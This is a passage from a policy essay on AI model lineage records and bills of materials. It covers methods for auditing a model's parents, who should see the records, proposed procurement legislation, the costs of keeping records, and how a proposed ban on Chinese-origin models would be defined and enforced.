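None of these systems helps with models that already exist. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) points out that publishers can falsify documentation, and that a model described in its model card as trained from scratch may be a modified copy. An auditor with access to a company's files could compare the record with training logs and purchase contracts. Without that access, an auditor can still compare the model with possible parent models.

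In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how well such comparisons match documented lineage. They used Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a large catalogue and calculated what share were Qwen models. The company VAIL compared the models' behaviour, and Cisco compared their weights.

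| Nemotron models built on | Qwen's share by behaviour | Qwen's share by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *14.9%* | *12.0%* |

Both methods put the groups in the right order. But these results are averages over groups, and an auditor usually has to decide about one model. The models built on Nvidia's own weights also behaved more like Qwen than expected from the catalogue, although their weights were no more similar to Qwen's than usual. One possible reason is that Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training text. An auditor who relied on behaviour alone could wrongly accuse Nvidia of copying weights. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of descent, not proof, and recommend combining disclosure with technical checks.

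Lineage records and audits work better together than either does alone. Comparing a model with one named parent is much more reliable than searching thousands of candidates, so even an unverified record makes an audit cheaper. A company that expects an audit also has more reason to name the right parent.

### Who should see the record

Software rules provide some experience with each possible audience for the record. At one extreme, the developer keeps the record to itself and attests that it exists. The payment card industry has a rule like this, which requires an inventory of the outside components in custom software but doesn't prescribe its form. Such inventories can work, since the organisations that responded best to Log4j had mature ways of tracking what they owned. But an outsider can't discover that a private record is wrong, and Brook's customers would still have to wait for Brook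 to warn them.

A regulator can demand a lineage record and punish a company that doesn't have one, as the FDA can with medical devices. But as hospitals have found, a list held by a regulator does little for customers in an emergency unless the regulator has enough staff to read it and pass on warnings. NIST's backlog of vulnerabilities suggests that regulators may struggle to keep up with this work.

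Customers could instead have a right to ask specific questions. US government contractors, for example, have to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that is wary of data collected outside a data protection regime. The company could ask for an attestation or an independent assessment on that point alone, without seeing the full list of sources. Experience with software suggests that this option is better for customers who can't analyse a list themselves, because the supplier can investigate once and give everyone the same answer. It works less well in an emergency, because Brook's customers won't know to ask about a defect in Alder-Base if they don't know that their chatbot descends from it.

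Giving every customer the record solves that problem and lets everyone in a chain of suppliers start searching on the same day. It would help companies like Brook and Cedar most, because they can test or replace a base model. For a customer that can do neither, the record may mostly produce false alarms, as SBOMs do for hospitals.

Publication is the best check on quality. Researchers found the missing components in SBOMs and the vague answers in the EU training summaries because they could read the documents. But public disclosure can be meant as a deterrent. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration is considering making US companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage the practice without restricting it. Companies that expect a disclosure to embarrass them will write as little as the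 rule allows.

A single rule can set different audiences for different parts of a model's lineage. The name and exact version of a parent model are good candidates for publication because they reveal little about a developer's methods and outsiders can often check them. The detailed history of a training mix is more sensitive and much harder for outsiders to check, so publishing it would harm the developer more and lead to fewer corrections.

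### Developing the specification and the demand together

Suppliers need to know what a record must contain before anyone can enforce a requirement, but they have little reason to help decide that until someone requires a record. Friedman and Leiserson propose working on the record's contents and the requirement at the same time.

A neutral nonprofit would bring together developers, customers, security specialists and government agencies to develop the specification. The memo's model legislation gives an official 540 days to finalise minimum elements for AI systems that the government buys. The official would have to consider a list of 21 fields but could reject any of them, because Friedman and Leiserson don't want to fix the contents in a statute while the technology is changing. The official would then have another 180 days to get the purchasing rules changed so that contracts for AI systems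 require a matching AIBOM.

If Congress passed this on 1 January 2027, the elements would be due in June 2028 and the change to the purchasing rules that December. Demand could begin sooner, because separate template language would require contractors to keep an inventory of their software, models, datasets and connected tools. The inventory would have to be detailed enough for a "timely assessment" of newly discovered risks. Contractors could keep it in any form but would also need a machine-readable SBOM.

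Friedman and Leiserson see risks in pursuing a specification or a requirement without the other. Work on a specification that no customers are waiting for could look like an "academic exercise", lose the participants it needs and drag on without a deadline. A requirement without a specification could force suppliers to present similar data in a different AIBOM for every buyer. Customers would struggle to process the different formats, and the industry might oppose the whole idea. Requiring companies only to keep internal records avoids these problems, but it relies on companies to vouch for themselves under deliberately vague rules.

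The history of SBOMs supports the diagnosis, since suppliers had little reason to provide them until customers asked. It also suggests that the plan is most likely to fail at the change to federal purchasing rules, which the 180-day deadline covers. The 2021 executive order relied on a similar change, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the proposal to make it has been open since 2023 and may never go forward. Writing the deadline into a statute would help, since a later president could not revoke it with a memorandum, but agencies can miss statutory deadlines.

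Friedman and Leiserson argue that a bill of materials is easy to enforce because a buyer can readily see whether it exists and is well formed, and a supplier whose product differs from the list has broken the contract. Buyers can check the form, but that isn't very reassuring, since a well-formed SBOM can be almost empty. Enforcing the contract works better for software than for models, because a buyer can't find an unlisted dataset by examining the weights.

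The interim inventory may be easier to enforce than the AIBOM, because a buyer can test the result. An agency could ask a contractor, without notice, which of its products descend from a particular dataset, and time the answer. A contractor that needed three weeks would not have an inventory fit for a timely assessment. To check accuracy, the agency could choose a dataset whose descendants it already knows.

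### Require records now or wait?

The first argument for waiting is that, five years after the executive order, nobody has shown that requiring SBOMs made anyone respond faster. OMB's complaint that the federal approach was unproven would apply even more strongly to a lineage requirement, which has less evidence behind it and no agreed contents. If the initial version required the wrong information, suppliers would build tools around it and later improvements would be harder. Large developers could handle the extra work more easily than small ones. A rule that produced mostly empty records could also give buyers false confidence.

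The case for acting now is that a model's lineage, unlike a program's list of libraries, is hard to recover later, especially once the people who chose the data have left. Waiting for proof that lineage records help is therefore riskier than it was for software, because every model trained in the meantime may stay undocumented for good. Waiting may also not produce that proof, since researchers can't measure how much the records help if hardly anyone keeps them.

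Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a lineage requirement would cost. Friedman and Leiserson expect automation to reduce the cost but give no figures. The available measurements cover only parts of the work. AIBoMGen's fraction of a second covers the computing time for one record but not the staff time needed to install the system or restrict training to it. Radanliev and colleagues report that automatic capture reduced manual oversight by 63%, but they tested their system in a simulated research environment with a model that predicts cancer outcomes, which is very different from a commercial developer's data pipeline.

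A simple comparison shows what would have to be true for records to pay off. Keeping a record is worthwhile if

*chance that someone needs it × cost of not having it > cost of keeping it*

Suppose a developer needs four hours to write a record by hand while training a model, and an investigator would need 40 hours to reconstruct it later. Writing these records saves time overall if investigators will need more than one in ten of them. They may need a smaller share for most of the millions of models on Hugging Face. If software captures the record and a person spends one minute checking it, the threshold falls to one in 2,400, not counting the work of setting up the software. The threshold would be lower still for a popular base model, where one missing record can delay hundreds of investigations, or for a model whose record would be impossible to reconstruct.

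These figures are invented, but they suggest that the case for acting now is stronger for keeping records than for sharing them. A rule could immediately require developers of widely used models to save information their software already has, such as hashes, exact versions and filter settings. It could leave the format and audience undecided until the specification is ready. If the records proved useless, the developers would have wasted some storage and a modest amount of engineering work. This doesn't answer the objection about false confidence, though private records would mislead fewer people than published ones.

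### A ban by origin

Some policies can't work without lineage records. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the Select Committee on the CCP (2026), in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, their investigation looked at where the models come from, how they were trained and how companies acquire them, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, as examples.

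The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The ban would have a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

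The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose network equipment was later removed under a $5 billion programme funded by Congress. In the foreword, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. This is right, and the usual purchase records are missing too. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. If so, an auditor searching their invoices for Chinese model suppliers would have found nothing.

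DoorDash could still tell the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. A spending threshold is a reasonable way to find the important uses, but it would miss a cheap model used for something sensitive. A lineage record would include that model.

A ban on Chinese models also has to define which models count as Chinese. Nvidia's Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-RLBFF is a useful test case because, as Techzine notes, it is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

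| The ban covers models that | Is Nvidia's model covered? | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company published | No | The publisher |
| Descend from a Chinese model's weights | Yes | Every parent, back to the first |
| Learned from a Chinese model's weights or output | Yes, possibly along with Nvidia models that use its own weights | Also the source of all generated training text |

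The first definition is easy to enforce, but an American company could avoid it by fine-tuning a Chinese model slightly and publishing it under a new name. The second requires complete records of parent models, which most models on Hugging Face lack. The third is probably unworkable at present because even careful developers have found unintended links through generated text. The House report also accuses Chinese developers of training on the output of American models, so the links run in both directions.

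Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence a rule needs depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to keep customers' data out of China, server location matters more than lineage, and IANS reports that the committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces this risk. If the purpose is to guard against a backdoor in the weights, the second definition identifies the models that need testing. Although the foreword describes derivatives as carrying the original model's behaviour, they don't inherit every defect, so descent is a reason to test a model but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

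A ban would also give some suppliers a reason to leave their base model out of the record, because naming it would lose them a federal contract. Suppliers that keep the record to trace defects have no such reason, since they benefit from its accuracy. Attestations backed by penalties would deter some false answers, and the government could compare weights where it has access to them. Cursor's base model became public only because a name leaked, so contracts for hosted products would have to give an auditor access to the weights.

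The hardest decision is how to treat the answer "base model not known." Accepting it would give contractors a reason not to ask. Rejecting it would exclude many harmless models whose publishers never filled in a tag, and would lead some contractors to guess. A workable rule might accept the answer for low-risk uses and require a comparison of weights for sensitive ones. The waiver process could handle models that can't be replaced quickly. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so an agency that learned of a forbidden parent only after signing the contract might have to keep using the model for that long.
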